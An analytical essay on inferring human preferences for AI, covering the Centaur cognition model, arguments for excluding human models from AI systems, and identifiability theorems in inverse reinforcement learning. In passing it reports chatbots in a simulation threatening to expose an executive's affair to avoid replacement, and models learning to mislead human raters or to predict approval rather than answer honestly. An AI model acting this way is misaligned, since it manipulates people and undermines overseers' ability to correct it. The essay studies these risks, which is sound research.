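The obvious remedy is to train a language model on what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

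Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices of people who weren't in its training data. Specialised cognitive models, including prospect theory and various models of learning, assigned 57%, and Llama without the extra training assigned 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. On a familiar task with a new story, Centaur assigned 60% to people's choices and the specialised model assigned 54%.

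Several critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which it did especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four. On two of them, it did so when given only the sequence of past choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their answers, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without any information about people's goals. Centaur was still significantly more accurate with the original text, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, so it was using some of the information that they removed.

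Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut theory on more experiments, using fourteen smaller models they had trained on the same data. They hid the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice, but left the past choices in place. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed their accuracy below chance, so past choices alone can't explain how well the models did with the full information.

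They also found that much of what the models learned was specific to the experiments in the training data, a more worrying result for anyone who wants a general human model. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models did better than the best model with no fine-tuning.

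Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time about someone who rarely switches, but it would never switch if it played alone. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play three tasks on its own and found its behaviour similar to people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also used three tasks but found systematic differences from human behaviour. O'Grady (2025) reports other criticisms from cognitive scientists, including that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed. In Centaur's favour, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories developed on its simulated participants can generalise to real ones.

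Inferring preferences with Centaur poses a more basic difficulty. Bayes' rule needs the probability of behaviour given a reward function, and Centaur has no separate input for a reward function. A researcher could describe a candidate preference in the instructions and use Centaur to estimate the probability of the person's choices. But this only works if the instructions strongly affect the predictions, which Liu and Ding's experiment puts in doubt. The results from Oh and Gobet are more encouraging, because the outcomes they hid often included the points that participants had won. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur as a model of behaviour and did not try to infer preferences with it.

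Centaur's training data also can't be used to link one person's behaviour across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected linked data for *Cross-Centaur* from 591 people who each did several of twelve tasks. They trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. This comes close to testing Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, though the tasks differ much more than two grids do.

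Some information did carry over between tasks, and the gains disappeared when the model received the wrong person's behaviour, but they were small. When the two tasks came from different categories, log loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the best untrained language model's in three of the four categories, and 0.08 lower in the fourth, where people learn by trial and error which option pays best. Some of that improvement came from training on the tasks themselves, so knowing the individual may have contributed even less. What carries over could be a preference, such as a taste for fairness, or a habit of thought, such as giving up on an option too early, and the model can predict the next choice without telling them apart.

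## The case for keeping detailed models of people out of AI systems

Some AI safety researchers argue that a powerful AI system would be safer without the kind of model Centaur's developers wanted, which represents human behaviour as accurately as possible. A system that corrects for somebody's loss aversion needs a model of that loss aversion, and it could use the same model to exploit them.

### What each proposal would forbid

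Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make the general case. By a human model they mean anything a system learns from people's statements, choices or approval, as well as any imitation of human thinking. A plain RLHF reward model therefore counts, even though it contains no account of how people think. They want more engineering work on making AI safe without human models, for example by letting people safely interrupt it, penalizing side effects, or building tools with precise formal goals, but they don't call for a ban on human models. They also suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, so that it is less likely to learn about people.

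Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to restrict the system itself. A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie could learn about material objects and technology without restriction, but it could represent minds only with models from an approved list. This limit covers its users, its programmers, distant alien civilisations and possibly the AI itself. The list might include a slightly better model of what the programmers intend, as long as it was too crude to help manipulate them. A Boltzmann formula with one parameter would presumably be allowed.

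Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a work of fiction, excerpted in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. There he adds that an AI should keep its thinking about different subjects separate, so that it never reasons about its operators while working out how to build a molecular tool.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes "STEM AI", a proposal to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. The system could work on protein folding or nanotechnology, but not on problems that require modeling people, including how to make other AI systems do what people want.

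### Knowing people makes manipulation easier

To manipulate someone, a system has to predict how they will react. A system with a good psychological model can already do that, so a fairly small change in how it uses its predictions could turn it into a manipulator. A developer's mistake could cause that change, and the same mistake would probably do less harm in a system that knew little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space".

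They also imagine a bug that reverses the sign of the system's objective. OpenAI researchers ran into this bug while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that normally kept the text fluent, and the two errors together left the text readable. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

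That reward model scored text roughly as the raters would, without any theory of how people think. The danger of a flipped sign therefore comes with any successful preference inference, so it is no reason to prefer a simple human model to a richer one. The same is true of blackmail, another of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries. If an AI cares about exactly what people value, an extortionist knows what to threaten, however the AI learned those values.

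One objection is that "close" is vague. Predicting people is different from acting on them. For example, a police department could train a simple model to predict which crimes will go unsolved, and nobody would worry that the model would commit crimes itself.

I think the argument holds up better as a claim about inspection.

A ban on all detailed reasoning about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on only the reasoning meant to mislead them. An inspector might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, and enforcing the broader ban would require tools that can at least do this. Telling whether the system aims to inform people or mislead them is much harder, because both require predicting their reactions.

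*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether persuasion needs a detailed model of the target. In its experimental game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Learning a particular two of those four would win the target over, but learning all four would lead them to a different proposal, so the persuader has to choose what to reveal. Some persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, while others had to find out by asking.

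When the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled if it could see this information and did no better than chance if it couldn't. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. With human targets, o3 beat the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see the information.

Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can persuade people without explicit reasoning about their minds. This weakens the case for a ban, since removing a system's psychological models might leave it persuasive. But o3 was trained on vast amounts of human writing, so the experiment didn't test a system with little information about people. o3's clearest advantage also came when the experimenters gave it information about the target, as Kumar and Garrabrant would expect.

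### Approval means less from a system that predicts it

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system, where people review its designs before anything is built. The reviewers' approval is useful evidence only if they approve good designs more often than bad ones, and a system that has learned what reviewers like can make a bad design look good.

Suppose one in five of the system's designs is good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows only about transport, reviewers might approve 10% of its bad designs, so an approved design would have a 69% chance of being good. If the system has also learned to predict approval, reviewers might approve 80% of its bad designs, and the chance would fall to 22%.

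Even when a system has no human model, reviewers can also select for bad designs that fool them. If engineers keep revising a system that produces only bad designs, and each design has a 10% chance of approval, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but argue that this selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside a system that models approval, which can search for a convincing design before anyone sees one.

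A system that understands people may also produce more good designs. In the example, two-thirds of its designs would have to be good, up from one-fifth, for approval to be as reliable a sign of a good design as before. That is a big improvement, but perhaps not impossible, since a bus network depends so much on human habits.

The argument is also strongest for tasks whose results people can check without relying on their overall impression, which are the tasks where it is least needed. Reviewers of a transit system, for example, can check reliability and travel times. No such measure exists for a fair division of an inheritance, and it is hard to see how a system could learn what is good in such cases without learning about people.

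*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites two experimental studies in which language models learned to mislead people when optimised for human feedback. These studies support the worry about optimising for approval, but they don't show that a detailed psychological model was responsible, because training can also reward a misleading habit that the system found by trial and error.

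### A simulated person might matter morally

People matter morally partly because they can suffer. If that capacity comes from how the brain processes information, a computer that reproduces the processing closely enough might create something that can suffer too. A system that tested its plans by simulating people's reactions could then create and discard many such beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating them "mind crime".

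A system may be able to predict people accurately without reproducing their feelings. An algorithm can predict that somebody will stop for donuts without reproducing how it feels to want one, and the human models that have so far helped infer preferences are much simpler than a person. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling people makes it more likely that a system will reproduce such feelings. They also argue that a system that predicts goal-directed people could end up containing a subsystem with goals of its own, though they think the added risk is small.

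It is hard to know which models of people are too detailed. Arbital suggests that a behaviourist genie might need a "nonperson predicate", a test that approves a computation only if it is certainly not a person. The test could reject some harmless computations, but it would have to approve enough of them for the AI to work, and the AI must not be able to find loopholes. Nobody has such a test, and until somebody does, this argument favours limiting how detailed human models get while still allowing simple ones.

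### What a ban would cost

Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can at best halve a set of equally likely behaviours, so picking out one behaviour in a million takes about 20 facts. So a system that knows very little about people will struggle to do what they want unless they can specify the task exactly. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this and see no current way to turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling people.

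Some valuable work has precise goals. Hubinger thinks advances in areas such as protein folding could bring enormous economic benefits and cure major diseases. But STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research, so it might make dangerous AI easier to build without making AI any safer. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that might help with alignment indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Such a copy would be the most detailed human model possible, so this plan would delay the use of human models, not avoid it.

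Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital proposal, doubts that developers would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. They might if one group had a long lead over its competitors, or if governments agreed on a ban. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people. If thinking about people were enough to cause a loss of control, something would already be deeply wrong with the design.

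The second point is less convincing than the first. The first developers of very powerful AI may have little time and no experience with such systems, and they might be able to control a narrow system well enough before they can do the same for a general one.

A ban could also interfere with human oversight. People can train a system by judging only its results, such as whether a proof is correct, or by judging its reasoning as well. Judging the reasoning can catch a dangerous method that happens to give good results, but the feedback also teaches the system how its overseers think. This could be most of what a physics system learns about people, whereas a system that writes advertisements already learns plenty about them from its task. So a developer who wants a physics system to know nothing about people may have to give up one of the main ways of checking its reasoning.

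Which risk is worse depends largely on how well people can oversee a system's reasoning. People will accept some human modelling in return for oversight if they expect the oversight to work, and have more reason to try banning such modelling if they expect it to fail.

These objections do not undermine Kumar and Garrabrant's more modest request. Suppose each of three safeguards would prevent 60% of accidents on its own. Together they would prevent 94% if they failed independently, but only 60% if they always failed together. An off-switch or a penalty for side effects probably fails for different reasons than preference inference does, so it is worth developing even for systems that model people.

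### Human models can form unasked

An AI system may still learn about people even if they are left out of its training data. A transit problem contains information about the passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some about whoever designed it. A capable system trying to acquire more resources would also have a reason to study the people who control them. STEM AI might therefore be fairly safe when it is only somewhat smarter than people, but much less safe beyond that.

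Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers a narrower use of the same idea. A system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Developers could try to prevent this by hiding information about people from the system, so that honest answers were easier to learn. Christiano expects the information to leak in through the things people make, and the training questions and answers could also reveal how people understand the world. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity" because it depends on keeping fixed facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He prefers methods that would still work if the AI understood people well.

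Testing for hidden knowledge is difficult too. A developer could train a second system to extract facts about people from the first one's internal states, and penalise the first whenever this succeeded. But a second system that already had information about people could give the right answers without extracting anything, and one that had very little might fail to detect what the first contained. The penalty could then replace an explicit human model, which inspectors might find, with one scattered through the system where they can't.

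Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the general problem as "epistemic exclusion", which means building an AI that never learns about a chosen subject, whatever else it learns. This requirement is very hard to meet for a subject as widespread as human behaviour.

### Recent attempts at filtering

Few people have taken up these proposals in 2025 or 2026. The clearest restatement is *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, a November 2025 essay in *Noema* by the law professor Martin Skladany. He wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data, including research on loss aversion, present bias and framing effects. Specialised medical and educational systems could be exempt. Governments could enforce the ban by inspecting random samples of training data and paying hackers to find forbidden knowledge in finished models.

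The list includes several of the biases that researchers have written into human models to improve preference inference. Skladany acknowledges that an AI might learn the same weaknesses from ordinary communication, but says that this is no excuse for doing nothing. That possibility is still a serious problem for the proposal, because novels, advertisements and arguments between friends contain plenty of evidence about how to influence people.

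His own opening example shows the limits of the ban. In an Anthropic simulation, chatbots found emails about an executive's affair and, to avoid being replaced, threatened to expose it. They could have learned from almost any newspaper that affairs are embarrassing, and they learned about this one from the emails.

Developers have made more progress in filtering out other kinds of knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information, such as material relevant to weapons, and trained new models on what was left. This reduced the models' harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading their abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and found that the method became more effective as models got larger.

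The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering training data as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and reduced data quality. All three problems would probably be worse when filtering out information about human psychology, because almost everything people write reveals something about how they think, whereas instructions for making a pathogen appear in relatively few documents.

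Filtering also can't stop a model from learning about its user during a conversation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without dangerous biological information could still use it when a search tool or prompt supplied it. A model with no training in psychology might likewise exploit a weakness the user has just described.

Other recent proposals sound similar but would keep something other than detailed models of people out of AI systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering out text that predicts AI will turn against people, in case models learn to behave that way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that AI trained to imitate people may absorb goals such as self-preservation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes an alternative, a predictor that is never trained to act or converse,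 but this predictor still aims to model the world accurately, including the people in it.

Nobody appears to have trained a capable language model without knowledge of human psychology and then tested whether it manipulates people less. Such an experiment would also need to measure how much worse the model became at understanding what people want.

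## Can behaviour show the difference between a preference and a mistake?

An AI system could know a great deal about people and still be unable to work out what they want. In 2015, Christiano described this difficulty as the "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. The system must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, and very hard even in a toy world.

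More data or computing power wouldn't help, because the system already has as much of both as it could use. It lacks an account of which actions were mistakes. If it copies the table, it will perform exactly as well as the person. To do better, it has to discard some of the person's behaviour, and the human model determines which parts. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair".

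He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where a simple error model is roughly right and has been good enough so far. He doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem about this problem. Here, π is a person's behaviour in every possible situation, R is a reward function, and p is a human model, so p(R) is the behaviour the model predicts for someone who wants R.

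*Theorem.* For any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a human model p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the model that predicts π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, but it means that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function at all. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over human models:

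P(behaviour | reward) = Σ over models of P(behaviour | reward, model) × P(model)

Without a prior opinion about which human models are plausible, this number is undefined. The stakes could also be high, because whatever a system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

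The obvious reply is that nobody would believe in a human model that ignores what the person wants. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that the same preference fails here, because some absurd explanations are very simple:

| Human model | Reward function | What this implies about the person |
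| --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want to do everything they do |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do |
| Follows a fixed rule | 0 for everything | They want nothing |

All three fit the behaviour perfectly. If the first is right, the graduate student who missed a deadline wanted to miss it.

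Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour is a million bits long. Applying a correct explanation's human model to its reward function also reproduces that behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The absurd explanations are close to this minimum because each needs only the million-bit program and a few extra lines.

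They also argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it needs extra information about which actions were mistakes, though this is a conjecture. If the brain had one part that stored a reward function and another that planned, the shortest program might copy that structure, making the sensible explanation about as short as the absurd ones. Christiano thinks the brain is much messier than that.

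Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't settle whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. We can take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the human model pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The predictions don't change, and the program grows by a few bits at most. Which version is shorter depends on the programming language, so it isn't evidence about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, or requiring the human model and reward function to be equally complex, but found neither likely to solve the problem.

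### Moving both options further away

In the earlier example, a person chose option A, worth 4 and available immediately, 73% of the time over option B, which was three steps away. Four human models fitted this choice equally well. We can now delay both options by three steps, so that A arrives in three steps and B in six.

The undiscounted model still compares 4 with 3 and predicts A 73% of the time. The hyperbolic model, in which B is worth 12, compares 4/4 = 1 with 12/7 ≈ 1.7 and predicts A only 33% of the time.

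| Human model | Inferred value of B | Share for A, original delays | Share for A, three steps later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting, β = 1 | 3 | 73% | 73% |
| Exponential discounting, 10% a step, β = 1 | 4.1 | 73% | 67% |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1, β = 1 | 12 | 73% | 33% |
| Foresight of two steps, β = 0.25 | anything | 73% | 50% |

If the person picks A in 33 of 100 such choices, the data favour the hyperbolic model over its closest rival by more than 300 to one. So new data can distinguish between models of humans that fitted the old data equally well.

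But we can't tell from the data whether the steep discounting is an error. Perhaps B is worth 12 to the person, and they give too little weight to anything far away. Or perhaps they dislike waiting, so that B is worth 3 to them after three steps and 1.7 after six, and they choose sensibly between these values. The two explanations predict the same choices at every delay. A system choosing for the person at the original delays should pick B if the discounting is an error and A if it isn't. The person loses 8 if the system wrongly picks A, and 1 if it wrongly picks B.

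The person usually chooses B in advance, but usually takes A once it is available immediately. Skalse and Abate note that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. However, a reversal shows only that the person disagrees with their earlier self, and somebody still has to decide which of the two was right.

A researcher could assume that the value of an outcome can't depend on how long ago the person chose it. That would rule out the dislike of waiting and make the reversal an error. The assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but the researcher would be adding it rather than inferring it from the choices.

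### The other 27%

The same problem arises in the plain Boltzmann model. Economists use their own version of IRL, called dynamic discrete choice, to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when households buy and sell cars. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields use almost the same formulas but explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economists' models, people always pick the best option, and their choices look random only because they respond to something the researcher can't see. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as error.

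Suppose A is worth 4, B is worth 3, and nobody discounts. If the person picks B 27% of the time by mistake, they get 3.73 on average, and a system that always gave them A would raise this to 4. If they pick B that often for good reasons that the researcher can't see, choosing for themselves is worth ln(e⁴ + e³) ≈ 4.31, and the same system would lower this to 4. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but taking the choice away from the person helps them only if picking B is a mistake.

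### When the human model is right

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what remains ambiguous when the researcher has the right human model and unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational person, several reward functions fit, but they all rank every policy in the same order, so the system can use any of them to compare policies. A perfectly rational person reveals less, because their behaviour identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest.

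This guarantee holds only if the system acts in the same environment as the person and discounts at the same rate. Suppose someone accepts a bet on a fair coin. They might value heads at 10 and tails at 0, or the reverse. The bet is worth 5 either way, so their behaviour is the same. If the system then has to decide whether to take the same bet on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the bet is worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second.

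Changing the discount rate causes a different problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the standard result that behaviour identifies rewards only up to a "potential". The researcher can attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s and use it to change the reward for moving from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the person's discount rate. Along any route, each number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the changes cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting point. If the system uses a different γ, the changes no longer cancel, and a different route can become the best one.

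Skalse and Abate prove that after any change, however small, in the discount rate or in how the environment responds to actions, two reward functions that fitted the data equally well can be as far apart as their measure allows. A short list of plausible reward functions may again avoid this worst case. Still, the result fits Christiano's argument. The data are enough for copying a person in familiar surroundings, but may not be enough for correcting the person's mistakes or acting somewhere new.

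### What extra assumptions buy

Researchers can get further by assuming something that behaviour doesn't show.

**Known rewards.** If researchers know what people want in some tasks, they can use those tasks to learn how people choose. Shah and colleagues' algorithm did this with simulated people, and Rawat and Rust describe a case with real ones, professional tennis players choosing where to serve. Economists could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. By also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices.

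Beliefs and preferences are very hard to separate when the reward is unknown. A tennis player who serves wide too often may overestimate how well it works, or may just enjoy it. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, behaviour provides ten numbers, one choice probability for each situation. Those ten numbers would have to determine 20 rewards, a discount rate, and 180 probabilities describing what the person believes each action will do.

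Economists often assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This removes the 180 unknowns, but it also rules out the kind of mistake that made Reddy and colleagues' players crash their spacecraft. Economists also often assume that one action in each situation has a known reward. For example, they might set the reward to zero from the moment someone stops reading a serialised story. If that number is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when conditions change.

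Assuming that people usually act well (near-optimality) rules out the possibility that someone hates everything they do, but it may not reveal much else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the behaviour of someone who learns to act well over time may reveal only which action they prefer in each situation, not how much better it is than the others. Adding a Boltzmann assumption makes it possible to bound the error in the inferred rewards.

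Assuming that people are close to optimal also can't reveal a mistake that somebody makes most of the time. The person in the example chose wrongly 73% of the time if B is worth 12, but only 27% of the time if they dislike waiting. A researcher who makes this assumption will prefer the second explanation, even if the first is true.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards up to a constant. The result holds only if the human model is right and the discount rate is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the person's policy π can already include what they would do in every environment.

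*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers deliberately changing the environment to detect a bias. Its simulated users repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates and learn from the results. Some users misperceive those results. For example, one might see 10% of successes as failures and 30% of failures as successes. An option that succeeds half the time then appears to succeed 60% of the time, so this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, and their classifiers did no better than chance after 800 choices. Seeing the real results as well would let the observer distinguish them.

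Another kind of user has confirmation bias and tends to ignore failures of an option they already believe in. An observer can detect this by forcing the option to fail repeatedly, since an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will stay. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to identify about 95% of users correctly, assuming biased and unbiased users were equally common. Biechy and colleagues say this would be far too disruptive for real users and that fabricating results should be prohibited. The test also assumes that everyone wants successes, so it would label someone as biased even if they stayed with the option simply because they liked it.

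Asking people whether they made a mistake still requires a human model to interpret their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes, and that they overlook their own biases. Answers can also depend on when people are asked. Skalse and Abate's naive gym member would probably say they wanted to exercise when asked on joining, but that they wanted to go home when asked at the time of the workout.

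People routinely assume that others' considered statements about their own mistakes are mostly right, and the assumption is fairly modest. Relying on these statements is probably the most practical way to tell a temptation from a preference, so long as the person has had time to think and nobody is trying to influence the answer.

### Deciding what counts as an error

People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern how people ought to choose given what they want. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

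Some of these judgements are easy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Hardly anyone would say these people wanted their spending to depend on those digits, so it is safe to call the effect a bias. To correct for it, a researcher still has to decide what each person would have paid without it.

Other judgements are harder. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. In another study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Loss aversion is similarly unclear, because a person who turns down a favourable bet may be making an error or may know how bad losing would feel.

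Simple human models also require these judgements. A Boltzmann model in IRL typically treats every consistent pattern in someone's choices as a preference and every inconsistency as an error. A hyperbolic model treats one consistent pattern, impatience, as an error instead. Writing the bias down at least lets other people see the judgement and dispute it.

Evidence other than behaviour might help to tell a preference from a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the cards he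 needs. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this hand.

If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see how she decides whether to call. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But reading the code this way works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain don't have names.

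## Does a more accurate human model give more accurate preferences?

Researchers can't observe a person's reward function directly, so their human models will always be partly wrong. Improving a model of behaviour helps only if it leads to more accurate inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues set out to prove that it usually does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the human model are harmless and found very few.

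### A nearly perfect model that gets the answer backwards

Hong and colleagues begin with bad news. In their example, a person picks a number *a* between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ)

The researcher wants to infer θ, which also lies between 0 and 1. Small numbers earn a higher reward when θ is near 0, and large numbers do when it is near 1.

Suppose the researcher sees a single choice, 0.99, and assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1. That choice is about 2.7 times as likely if θ is near 1 as if θ is near 0, so the researcher infers that θ is near 1.

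But this person has a θ near 0 and is a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number in a minute interval around 0.99. Otherwise, they behave exactly as the model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick from it only about once in 1,700 choices. The inferred reward is about as wrong as it could be, even though the human model is almost perfect.

The general theorem shows that, for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed human model and any set of data, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error for that person is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

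This result is less worrying than it sounds. In the example, another hundred choices would almost certainly give an estimate of θ near 0. The proof works for a larger dataset only if the person has a separate quirk at every action the researcher recorded. Real biases don't depend on which actions a researcher records, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial.

### When the error has a limit

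The good news is a bound on the error:

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(π* ‖ π̃)

- θ* is the true set of reward parameters, θ̃ is the inferred set, and ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is the squared distance between them. The expectation is over the datasets the person might have produced.
- π* is how the person really behaves, and π̃ is how the human model predicts that someone with the true reward function would behave.
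- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If a person picks A 73% of the time, a model that predicts 65% has a divergence of 0.015, and one that predicts 50% has a divergence of 0.11. The average is over the situations the person gets into.
- c measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on the reward.

The bound requires *strong log-concavity* for both the person and the model. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

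With plenty of data, the inferred reward fits the data at least as well as the true reward under the assumed model, because the algorithm maximizes fit. The improvement can't exceed the KL divergence, which is the gap between the true reward's fit and a perfect fit. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least (c/2)d². If d is the distance between the inferred and true rewards, then (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence, which rearranges to the bound.

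How useful this bound is depends on c. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. If the possible rewards never make either choice more than 95% likely, 2/c is about 42. If they can make a choice 99.9% likely, 2/c is about 2,000, and the bound constrains very little.

Hong and colleagues defend the assumption with an example about ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make them switch to vanilla. But planning can break this pattern. They describe a 3-by-3 grid in which, as the reward parameter rises, going up from the centre is best between 0 and 4, worse than the alternatives between 4 and 6, and best again between 6 and 10.

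### What the tests measured

The experiments tested whether reward error stays small when the human model is slightly wrong. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The algorithm had to infer the goal's value. It assumed the person was noisily rational, but the person either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. Reward error rose with the divergence between person and model, but less than proportionally.

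These results are more reassuring than the theory behind them. Hong and colleagues also prove a bound on the divergence for people whose discount rate differs from the assumed one. With the grids' five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 500, while a model that guesses at random among five actions never has a divergence above 1.6.

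In Lunar Lander, the algorithm inferred the position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed, and others had not finished learning to fly. Reward error again stayed small when divergence was small. But each learner was frozen at one stage of training, whereas a real learner changes during the demonstrations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that several earlier methods for modelling human error also assume that behaviour stays fixed.

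For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights of their ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then improved the human model by making it act like this same policy with probability α and fly almost perfectly otherwise. As α rose, both the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell.

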